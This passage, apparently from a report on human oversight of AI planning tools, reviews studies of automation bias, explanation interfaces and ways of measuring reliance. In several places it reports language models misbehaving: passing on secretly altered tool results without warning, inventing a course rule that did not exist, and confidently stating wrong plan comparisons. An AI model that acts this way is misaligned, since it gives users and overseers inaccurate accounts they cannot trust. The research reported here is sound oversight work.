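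Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors, using 916 pairs of functions. Each pair consisted of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Some of the notes were true, and others were fabricated claims that a missing check was present or that an existing check was missing.

True notes barely helped, raising accuracy by only two percentage points when the models saw all of them. False assurances clearly hurt performance. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they helped the DeepSeek model. It correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes, apparently because the alarm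 led it to look for the check and find it.

Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, then subtracted the shift for alarms from the shift for assurances. A positive result means that the models followed false assurances more than false alarms. Across seven models that they had not used to develop the measure, the average was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24).

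The models could often have caught the false assurances. During the audits, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. On new examples, showing it the results of this check raised its detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by six points, which was not statistically significant. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help a lot at first, but most of the gain disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on other functions.

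Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that models deferred to a tool in a task closer to an engine's calculations. They gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, and secretly altered the tool's results. The models passed on the wrong number 35.5% of the time on average, and almost as often on problems they could solve without the tool. The rate ranged from 5% for one model to 60% for another. Some models expressed doubt about the result in their reasoning, and even worked out the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one, usually without a warning.

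Neither experiment involved planning, and both used deliberately corrupted tools. A real planning engine is usually right about the formal model it receives, so a front end that freely overruled it would probably do more harm than good. The results support only the limited conclusion that an approver should not count the front end's summary as an independent second opinion on the engine's plan. "Feasible" and "optimal" are also assurances, and most of the models in Liu and Gao's study tended to accept assurances without checking them.

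A separate checking step might also help here, but it would need something to check against. Liu and Gao's models had the full code for this. A front end that receives only the engine's output can confirm that A, B and C take eight hours in the model, but can't detect that the road to clinic B is closed.

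## Asking a plan questions

The dispatcher may have heard on the radio that the road to clinic B is closed, which the front end can't detect. They may also know that clinic A received half its order yesterday. Neither fact is in the formal model, and a one-line summary gives the dispatcher little chance to use either. If they can ask what the truck could do instead, they can combine this knowledge with the engine's calculations.

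The ability to question a plan is the strongest case for conversation as an aid to oversight. A summary contains only the facts that the front end selected, but a question can bring out one that it omitted. The planning engine can compute the answer, so the front end doesn't have to make up a plausible one. The reply can also describe the drawbacks of a change in terms the approver understands, such as which clinics would have to wait, and leave the approver to decide whether the change is worth it.

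The answers can also come quickly. In tests by Lera-Leri and colleagues on project schedules with 30 to 90 activities, the step that finds the reasons behind an answer took a median of 3.3 seconds. By comparison, Microsoft's planners had sometimes waited days for an engineer to explain a plan.

### Conflict sets and correction sets

Suppose the dispatcher asks why the plan leaves out clinic D. One way to compute an answer is to find conflict sets and correction sets. A conflict set is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, and removing only some of them would not be enough.

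Fouilhé and colleagues define both formally. Let *G* be all the goals under discussion.

- A subset *C* of *G* is a conflict set if no plan achieves all of *C*, but for every proper subset of *C* some plan achieves all of it.
- A subset *R* of *G* is a correction set if some plan achieves everything in *G* except *R*, but no plan achieves everything in *G* except a proper subset of *R*.

The goals are to serve clinics A, B, C and D. Any two fit into the eight-hour shift, and so do A, B and C together. The other groups of three need nine or ten hours, so the conflict sets are {A,B,D}, {A,C,D} and {B,C,D}. All four clinics don't fit either, but they aren't a conflict set because the remaining three still don't fit after the dispatcher drops A.

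The correction sets are {D}, {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C}. Dropping D alone gives the engine's plan. A dispatcher who wants to keep D has to drop two of A, B and C, because dropping only A, for example, still leaves nine hours of work.

A group of goals is achievable exactly when it contains no complete conflict set, so a correction set must include at least one goal from each conflict set. D belongs to all three, so removing D is enough. *IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé, 2025) gives a sample conversation that relies on the same fact. A user planning a family's afternoon sees three conflicts and asks whether one goal is in all of them. The front end identifies the delivery of grandma's groceries and confirms that dropping it would make all the other goals achievable together.

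Finding a conflict set takes repeated runs of the engine. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, describes a simple method for a satellite scheduler. The software starts with a set of items that can't all be scheduled together, removes one and checks whether the rest are still impossible. If they are, the item stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The software repeats this for each item. For the clinics, removing A leaves nine hours of work, which is still too much, so A stays out. Removing B as well leaves C and D, which fit, so B goes back in. C and D also go back in when they are tested, so the conflict set is {B,C,D}. Starting with a different clinic can produce a different conflict set.

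Listing all the conflict sets can be much harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If a driver had twenty equally long deliveries and time for only ten, every group of eleven would be a conflict set, for a total of 167,960.

### Turning the sets into answers

Fouilhé and colleagues collected their question types by interviewing the intended users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Four of the types concern goals that the current plan doesn't meet. For the plan that serves A, B and C, the answers about D would be:

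| Question | Computed from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why isn't D served? | Conflict sets | D conflicts with A and B together, with A and C together, and with B and C together |
| What if I insist on D? | Conflict sets | The truck could no longer serve both A and B, both A and C, or both B and C |
| Can the truck serve D? | Conflict sets | It is not possible |
| How can the truck serve D? | Correction sets | Give up A and B, or A and C, or B and C |

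For the first three questions, the software takes each conflict set that consists of D and goals the plan already meets, and removes D. The truck can't meet both D and all the goals left in that set. For the last question, the software takes the correction sets that don't contain D and lists the goals in them that the plan currently meets.

None of these answers uses the priorities. From them, the dispatcher learns that serving D would make two clinics wait, and then chooses which two. If the dispatcher knows that the road to B is closed, B has to wait anyway, so serving D delays only one more clinic. The dispatcher can make that judgement without being able to read the formal model.

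The wording still matters. The reply "It is not possible" rests on an unstated assumption that the user doesn't want to give up anything the plan already achieves. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this reading because human planners had answered such questions that way. A dispatcher could easily take the reply to mean that the truck can't reach D at all. The language model that words the reply also receives the correction sets, so it can add what the user would have to give up to reach D, but it may leave this out.

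Shortening an answer can also mislead. When there are hundreds of conflict sets, a front end has to choose which to mention, and one is enough to explain why D is missing. But if the answer says only that D conflicts with A and B, which is true, a dispatcher may drop A to make room for D and then find that B, C and D don't fit together either. Anyone deciding what to change needs a correction set.

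In Khan's small test on one satellite schedule, a system that built its explanations separately from the scheduling engine gave a wrong cause for the result in 29% of cases. Whenever several kinds of constraint jointly blocked a request, it missed at least one of them. Khan's own method derived each explanation from the engine's constraints, and all 15 constraints it cited passed a check against the formal model. Khan works for a company that develops this kind of software.

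A language model can still leave out correct reasons when it turns them into prose. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reasons behind 130 answers about degree plans and project schedules. When the reasons were in a plain list, its explanations mentioned 64% of them for the degree plans and 69% for the project schedules. When the input also showed which reasons were connected, the figures rose to 84% and 85%. The plain list was enough for complete explanations when there were fewer than five reasons.

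The reasons in that study were constraints rather than goals. For the clinics, the conflict would be between the demand to serve D, the requirement to score at least 12 and the eight-hour limit on the shift. The sets of goals don't include the shift limit, so a dispatcher who sees only those might not think to ask for overtime.

A question can also contain a false assumption. In one example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, a student asks why a programming course is not in semester 3. The engine finds no conflict, and taking the course then would have been just as good. When the researchers put the question directly to a language model, its answer was that the change would violate the prerequisite timing of other courses. The student would have learned a rule that didn't exist and probably stopped considering an equally good alternative. A front end can avoid this by running the engine before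 generating an explanation.

### Whether such explanations help

There is decent evidence that explaining goal conflicts helps people find better trade-offs, even without a language model. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, a study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues for the 2022 planning conference ICAPS, tested these explanations with crowd workers on three planning tasks: a family's afternoon, package deliveries and a Mars rover's schedule. Each task had 100 participants, many of whom took part in more than one.

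The participants chose which goals the next plan had to meet, looked at the result and tried again. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and better plans earned a larger bonus payment. Half could also ask why a plan didn't meet a particular goal, and got answers such as "Because then you cannot bring your kid to the music school."

People who could ask questions averaged higher scores in all three tasks throughout the 30 minutes. The difference was statistically significant the whole time for the family's afternoon and became so after about 15 minutes for the deliveries. It was mostly not significant for the rover, which had 102 conflict sets compared with 25 and 37 in the other tasks.

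Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but applied no equivalent filter to the other group. This may have inflated the benefit, because people who don't ask questions may also put less effort into the task. It also limits what the result shows about oversight, because critics worry most about approvers who sign off without asking anything, and the study excluded such people.

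### Chat compared with a menu

Fouilhé and colleagues then tested whether a language model makes these explanations more useful. They recruited 131 lay participants and gave 66 of them a chat interface where they could type questions or pick from suggestions. The other 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers in standard wording. The same software computed the conflict sets and correction sets for both groups.

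After a video and a practice task, participants had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon for a parent and two children. There were 19 activities, worth 1 to 3 points each, with 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. The best achievable score was 27, which required giving up six activities, including one of the five most valuable, the parent's drink with friends. The language models didn't have the point values, so they could explain the conflicts but couldn't recommend which activities to choose.

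| | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | 0.33 | −0.16 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier. This is slightly worrying for oversight, because people felt that the chat had helped them more but didn't measurably plan better. Scores varied widely within each group, so the study may have failed to detect a small real benefit.

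The chat group asked half as many questions but got more information from them. A question such as "Can I add anything else?" made the software check every remaining activity, so the average participant's 11.4 questions triggered the equivalent of about 42 queries. This is an advantage of natural language over a menu that handles one goal at a time.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.33, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. It was statistically significant, while the correlation in the menu group was not. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engage more with the chat benefit more from it. They could be right, but they did not assign participants to ask more or fewer questions, so people who were more motivated or better at the task may have both asked more and scored higher.

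The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions by hand, and the front end had identified both the type of question and the goals it concerned in 91. In most of the other nine, it asked for a clarification it didn't need, or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without consulting the software that computes the conflicts. The second error is more worrying than the first, which only wastes time, because the answer may look just like a computed one. To help users spot misunderstandings, the interface showed how it had interpreted each question it passed on for computation.

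Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the summarised explanations were correct. That matters here because the language model often had to condense a long list of conflicts, and a true but partial answer can mislead, as in the earlier example of dropping A to make room for D.

The interface also showed participants which activities each plan included, but not the sequence of actions, so they could not have noticed a plan that sent the car to the wrong place. As in the earlier study, the researchers excluded people who never used the explanations, this time from both groups.

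### Faster answers, with some errors

The smaller study by Horn and Gnad showed the clearest gains from natural language. Its ten novices solved more tasks with the PlanCopilot chat than with PlanPilot's commands, in about a third of the time. Practice explains only part of the gap. People who started with the commands needed about 52 minutes with them and then 12 with the chat, while those who started with the chat needed about 20 minutes and then 38 with the commands. Mistyped commands and software crashes accounted for all the unsolved tasks.

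PlanPilot answers questions about the full set of possible plans. In the clinic example, twelve selections fit into the shift. If the dispatcher insists on D, four remain. Insisting on any one of A, B or C leaves five, so D is the most restrictive choice. For common questions like this, Horn and Gnad gave the language model a fixed sequence of commands to run. Without these sequences, the model worked out its own approach each time and occasionally made subtle mistakes, such as reading a count as a fraction.

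Some errors remained even with the fixed sequences. Besides the one inconsistent figure in the logs, the front end sometimes failed to pick the action that kept the most plans open, although it had the numbers. Horn and Gnad also report wrong comparisons of plans, stated confidently. When one participant switched to German, the front end confused lifting a requirement with forbidding the action. In the clinic example, lifting the requirement to serve D would make all twelve selections available again, while forbidding D would leave only eight.

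Horn and Gnad describe these errors as rare and say a follow-up question could fix them, but a user has to suspect an error before asking about it. The participants worked on assigned tasks that a supervisor read out, which is more structure than most approvers have. One participant did point out that the language model could be wrong.

This study and the one by Fouilhé and colleagues show that novices can question a planning engine through chat and like doing so. Neither study included deliberately wrong plans, so they don't show whether the questioning helps novices catch errors.

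### Who chooses the questions

Conversation can strengthen oversight only if people ask useful questions, but in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the system had suggested 61.7% of the questions the chat group asked. The researchers added the suggestions because lay users in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions and so had asked fewer than expected, covering a narrow range.

Suggested questions can lead people to real problems. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) studied 24 young adults who used an assistant to explore two proposed laws on AI. One participant followed a suggested question about a bill's 60-day data retention rule, realised that the bill didn't say what would happen to the data afterwards, and proposed clarifying this. The researchers also concluded that suggested questions steered what participants explored, even though they regarded their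 final judgements as their own.

The economist Martino Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, argues that an AI assistant's power lies largely in which questions it asks and in what order. An assistant that asks whether you want meat or fish has already narrowed the choice of restaurants. Banchio considers this useful when the assistant's aims match the user's, and risky when the company behind it earns money from advertising or longer conversations. A workplace planning tool is less likely to carry advertising, but its vendor still has little reason to suggest questions that make the tool's plans look bad.

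Suggested questions can narrow a search even when there is no conflict of interest. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, participants often picked a suggestion that asked whether they could enforce any other goals while keeping the current ones. The answer shows which goals can be added, but not whether replacing a current goal would give a better plan. Suppose the dispatcher starts with clinic D because it has the highest priority, then adds A. They ask whether they can add anything else while keeping both, and the correct answer is no. They stop at a score of 11 and never learn that A, B and C together score 12.

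Starting with the most valuable goals is a natural strategy, and Eifler and colleagues found it in 19% of participants' descriptions of how they approached the task. Fouilhé and colleagues don't report whether the popular suggestion kept anyone from finding a better plan. A front end could reduce that risk by also suggesting a question about trade-offs, such as "What could I gain by dropping D?"

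The suggestions in that study also covered only conflicts between goals. The prompt for the language model that worded the explanations included the line, "The task is impossible to change, nothing can be rescheduled." That was true in the experiment, but in a real dispatch office someone could extend the shift or correct an estimate, and those changes may be the most important things to ask about.

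People do want to ask about the model itself. When Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know, 14% of the answers were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. An approver who asks this kind of question might discover that the formal model leaves out something the drivers do every day, which a list of conflicting goals would not reveal.

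Experienced users may need less prompting, but their questions can be narrow too. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites research in which people who knew a domain well tended to ask about the reasons for a specific part of the plan rather than how the whole plan worked. A dispatcher will probably notice that D is missing and ask about it. They are less likely to ask whether all the job durations in the model are accurate, because no single part of the plan looks wrong.

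Other systems already answer questions about assumptions. *OptiChat* (2025) lets users ask, for example, what would happen if customer orders fell by a third. Khan's scheduler searches for the smallest change that would make a rejected request possible, such as accepting a cloudier image or adding a ground-station contact, then re-solves the full problem to confirm that the change works. The designer still decides which changes a system can suggest, so a dispatcher won't be told about overtime if nobody has listed it as an option.

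Gaikwad and colleagues recommend presenting each suggestion as one of several options and leaving room for people's own questions. For planning, at least one suggestion should probably challenge the plan's assumptions. For example, the dispatcher could ask, "What happens if the truck loses half an hour?" The engine can then solve the problem again with a shorter shift, which would show that the plan has no slack.

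## Why people defer to automated advice, and how deference is measured

The dispatcher could ask what happens if the truck loses half an hour, or just press "approve". Psychologists have studied choices like this since the 1990s, mostly with tools that gave a warning, a number or a diagnosis rather than a plan or a paragraph of prose. They have found several reasons why people go along with a tool even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

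### From the cockpit to the laboratory

The research began in aviation, where computers were taking over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with screens in place of most dials, in scenarios where they could make omission and commission errors. They proposed that people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking about it.

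In a 1999 laboratory study, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick divided 80 student volunteers into two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half flew a basic simulator with an automated aid, and the other half had only the flight instruments. Those with only the instruments had a much higher response rate. People may miss an event simply because it is hard to notice, so an unaided group is needed to show how much of the problem comes from the aid.

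Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same kind of comparison and recorded what people looked at before they decided. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an alarm went off, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Clicking a tank, flow meter or history graph showed its reading for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the students had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

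Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault and, for some students, also listed the repair steps or carried them out. The researchers warned these 42 students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right, and the nineteenth was wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 found the real cause of the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. Whether the aid only gave a diagnosis or did the whole repair made no significant difference to how many students followed its wrong diagnosis.

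The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Even with the nineteenth fault included, the aided students averaged about 98%. Following the aid was therefore sensible on average, but it failed in the one case where students needed their own judgement. People who approve a good planning engine's output are in much the same position.

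### Looking without seeing

Only seven of those 18 errors came from students who had stopped checking. In the other 11 cases, the student had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did on an ordinary fault.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid, then asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all the readings, but four could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis,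 when the flow had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing about all the contradictory evidence.

These results fit the account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, automation bias arises mostly because people withdraw attention from a task that a machine seems to be handling. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the tool. This is easier to understand when other work competes for their attention, but researchers have also found automation bias in people who had only one task.

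A log of which screens the approver opened is therefore weak evidence of oversight for a planning tool. Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair, 11 would have passed a check based on such a log. A dispatcher can open the route map, look at the closed road to clinic B and still approve the plan.

### Saving effort and sharing responsibility

People check automated advice somewhat less as checking gets harder. In the first life-support experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to verify. When they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The drop was largest among students whose aid carried out the repairs. They usually looked at the readings but left out the interventions.

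Objecting can also take more work than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, against tables from company reports and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

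Participants with this extra step rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people slightly less willing to object, whether or not the objection was justified. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. Rejecting a plan also takes extra work in many dispatch offices, where approval is one click but rejection means finding a better plan and perhaps phoning several clinics.

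A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so this doesn't show that incentives never work. People may also have been trying hard already, and some of the tables may have been too difficult.

People may also check less carefully when they think someone else shares the responsibility. Psychologists have long observed this in groups, and it could apply to a person working with a computer. The dispatcher may assume whoever built the formal model confirmed the job durations, while the model's builder assumes the dispatcher will notice a wrong one. A language front end seems to add another checker, though it may be unable to verify the durations. Most experiments described here tested one person using one tool, without colleagues or an employer, so they provide little evidence about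 how much shared responsibility matters.

### Trust learned from a good record

People also check a tool less as they come to trust it, and trust tends to grow as the tool keeps being right. Checking less saves effort and usually does no harm, which encourages people to check even less. Manzey and colleagues expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect in the opposite direction, and they tested this in their second experiment. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

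Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. After the early failure, students' stated trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline, and they opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. People can apparently regain trust in a tool and still keep checking it.

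The number of earlier correct diagnoses mattered less than expected. Among students who had not seen an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. These numbers are small, but they show no sign of deference growing with every success, at least over a couple of hours.

Beck and colleagues found no effect of early experience. The first three figures were all correct for half their participants and all wrong for the other half, but both groups treated the next seven about the same. Feedback may explain why the two studies differ. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students found out that the aid had failed. The people checking emissions figures apparently got no such signal and could learn from a wrong figure only if they noticed it themselves. People who approve plans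 may be closer to the second situation. If the dispatcher approves A, B and C when A and D would have been better, the truck still makes three deliveries and the dispatcher gets no signal that another plan was better.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors than those with a more favourable view, but they also rejected more correct figures.

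### Experts doing their own work

Much of this evidence comes from students and online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think this could explain a large part of the problem. Among the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had experts do tasks that fitted their own work. Three of the nine also used experts and realistic tasks, but the evidence in those was much weaker.

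By contrast, five of the studies that found automation bias had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answers and earned more by finishing quickly. In two others, people with relevant expertise did tasks that were not part of their jobs. (The survey's breakdown adds up to ten studies rather than nine.)

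This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on comparing a few studies that also differed in other ways. For example, Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present.

Experts are susceptible too. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still got the mode wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task close to their routine work. They did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

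The AI estimates improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also recorded an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice overturned an expert's correct first assessment. The time limit did not make these cases more common, but when they occurred under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI system and ended up further from the true value. Experts with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the system less.

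Some of those reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice, since a person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same answer. Even so, the result suggests that expertise reduces deference without removing it, and that time pressure can undo part of that reduction. A dispatcher who approves routes for drivers they know closely resembles the experts in these studies, while someone who approves forty plans in a morning for depots they have never visited may behave more like the online workers.

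### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust advice because it comes from an algorithm. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. Hospital staff who get too many warnings may start to ignore them all, including the correct ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

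In the emissions study, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure from a BlackBerry report. Recognising that it was correct required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Lack of knowledge probably explains the rejections better than dislike of AI. A planning engine's best plan can look wrong for similar reasons, for example when it leaves out the clinic with the highest priority. An approver who tries to correct such a plan may make it worse.

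### Measuring reliance with a first answer

Overall accuracy can hide both failures. To separate them, researchers can ask people for an answer before they see the tool's advice, then see whether they change it. Two measures follow from this:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user holds firm.

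Both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal reviewer would score 1 on each. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 decisions, with the results below.

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer starts right | 60 cases, all stay right | 10 cases: 2 hold firm, 8 switch |
| Reviewer starts wrong | 20 cases: 12 switch, 8 do not | 10 cases, all stay wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 2/10, or 0.2. The advice corrects 12 decisions and spoils 8, so the number of right decisions changes by

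20 × 0.6 − 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 12 − 8 = +4.

The reviewer provides poor oversight, stopping only two of the tool's 20 errors. The reviewer makes 74 right decisions with the tool, up from 70 without it, but the tool alone would have made 80. An employer might still report the increase as proof that the person and the tool work well together.

Another reviewer facing the same cases might have a relative AI reliance of 0.4 and a relative self-reliance of 0.6. The advice corrects 8 decisions and spoils 4, so this reviewer also ends up with 74 correct decisions, but stops six of the tool's errors. If a bad plan could cause serious harm, the employer should probably prefer the second reviewer, though accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

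The example also shows why error rates from different studies are hard to compare. The first reviewer's eight harmful switches are 8% of all decisions, but 80% of the decisions in which wrong advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Anyone comparing a figure such as the pathologists' 7% with a rate from another experiment needs to know which decisions each percentage is based on.

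These measures work best when there is one right answer. For estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the dispatcher first estimates that a delivery will take two hours, the front end estimates four, and the dispatcher settles on three. The weight of advice is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the dispatcher ignored the advice, and 1 means the dispatcher adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

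Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. In their own analysis, which used a related method, the AI system's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's first estimate. The weight of advice doesn't show whether moving towards the advice improved the answer, because that depends on whether the advice was correct.

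Planning makes all of these measures harder to use. Few approvers draw up their own plan before they see the engine's, and asking them to do so may change how they treat the advice. Plans also vary in quality by degree. In the clinic problem, the plan A and D is slightly worse on paper than A, B and C, but may well be better on a day with delays.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test, which mixes known errors in with correct outputs, doesn't need a first answer. Beck and colleagues scored theirs with two rates:

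- undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
- overcorrection = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs.

These correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance, and can also show which errors people catch. In the emissions study, participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31%.

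A plan can contain both kinds of error. A summary that gives a delivery time of 10:00 when the schedule has 11:00 is like a spelling error, and anyone who compares the summary with the schedule will find it. A plan that matches the formal model perfectly but breaks a rule about drivers' rest breaks is more like the errors that most participants missed. A test that contains only the first kind will make oversight look better than it is.

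The test also needs a group that works without the tool's advice, like the 14 students in the life-support experiment. Beck and colleagues had no such group, so their results show which errors got through but not how many mistakes the same people would have made extracting the figures themselves. For planning software, the comparison group might check the engine's raw output without the front end's summary.

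Accuracy scores also depend on how often errors appear. Beck and colleagues did not score the first three figures because they were part of the experiment's set-up. Four of the remaining seven were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. This mix favours sceptics, so the finding that they were more accurate may not hold for a tool that is nearly always right. With few errors to catch, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct outputs than they gain by catching wrong ones.

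A realistic test of a good planning engine would therefore contain few bad plans and require many reviews. If one plan in fifty is bad, researchers need 1,000 reviews to observe 20 chances of catching an error. Manzey and colleagues instead gave each of many people a long run of correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one. This design tests how people respond to an unexpected first failure, but it yields only one result per person.

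It is also hard to test the same person twice, because reviewers who have found a planted error know that the tool can fail, and the life-support results suggest that they will then check more carefully. An organisation could use this effect to train its approvers, but an auditor measuring their usual behaviour has to allow for it.

For the clinics, researchers could plant an error by entering the wrong duration for a job, having the summary wrongly state that the truck can't reach D, or adding a message about a road closure that the plan ignores. To test for omission errors, they could include a refrigeration fault that the software does not flag. The approver would need access to the evidence that reveals each problem, because otherwise they could catch it only by luck and the test would not measure oversight.

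### What changes with repeated use

Most experiments last an hour or two, but a dispatcher may use the same tool every working day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. They propose separating four effects. Suppose a company measures the share of good approvals in the sixth month of a trial, for four groups of dispatchers.

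| Experience with the tool | Good approvals in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Got it for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Had it all along | 82% |
| Had it until month six, then lost it | 75% |

The immediate effect, +8 points here, is the difference between people using the tool for the first time and people who have never had it. The habituation effect, −6 points, is the difference between long-term users and first-time users. Adding these gives the global effect of +2, the benefit the company gets by month six. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. Here it is −5, so the dispatchers have become worse at judging plans on their own.

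An afternoon's experiment with new users would measure something like the +8 and miss the rest. Conversely, a tool can do harm at first and become useful once people have learned when to ignore it, and a short test would then underestimate its value.

A negative habituation effect could mean that the dispatchers had started to accept everything, or that they had grown tired of the tool and begun to ignore it even when it was right. These problems need different remedies. Seeded errors could help to tell them apart, because growing deference would raise undercorrection, while growing disregard would raise overcorrection. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the users.

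A proposed staggered design would estimate all four effects by assigning people at random to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times or stop at different times. In many trials, researchers instead decide at random, for each decision, whether to show the advice. This requires fewer people but mixes the effects together. A dispatcher who has the tool on Monday and not on Tuesday may bring Monday's habits to Tuesday's plans, so those plans don't show how someone who had never used the tool would decide. The staggered design avoids this bias, but its estimates are less precise for the same number of people.

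Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation. They say that many language models don't meet these conditions, but that the same concerns about changing behaviour apply to them. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a planning front end halfway through a trial, dispatchers may start to approve different plans because their own habits have changed or because the new model writes different summaries. Researchers would need to keep the same version throughout, or at least record when it changed and analyse the periods before and after separately.

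## What happened when planning tools recommended a plan

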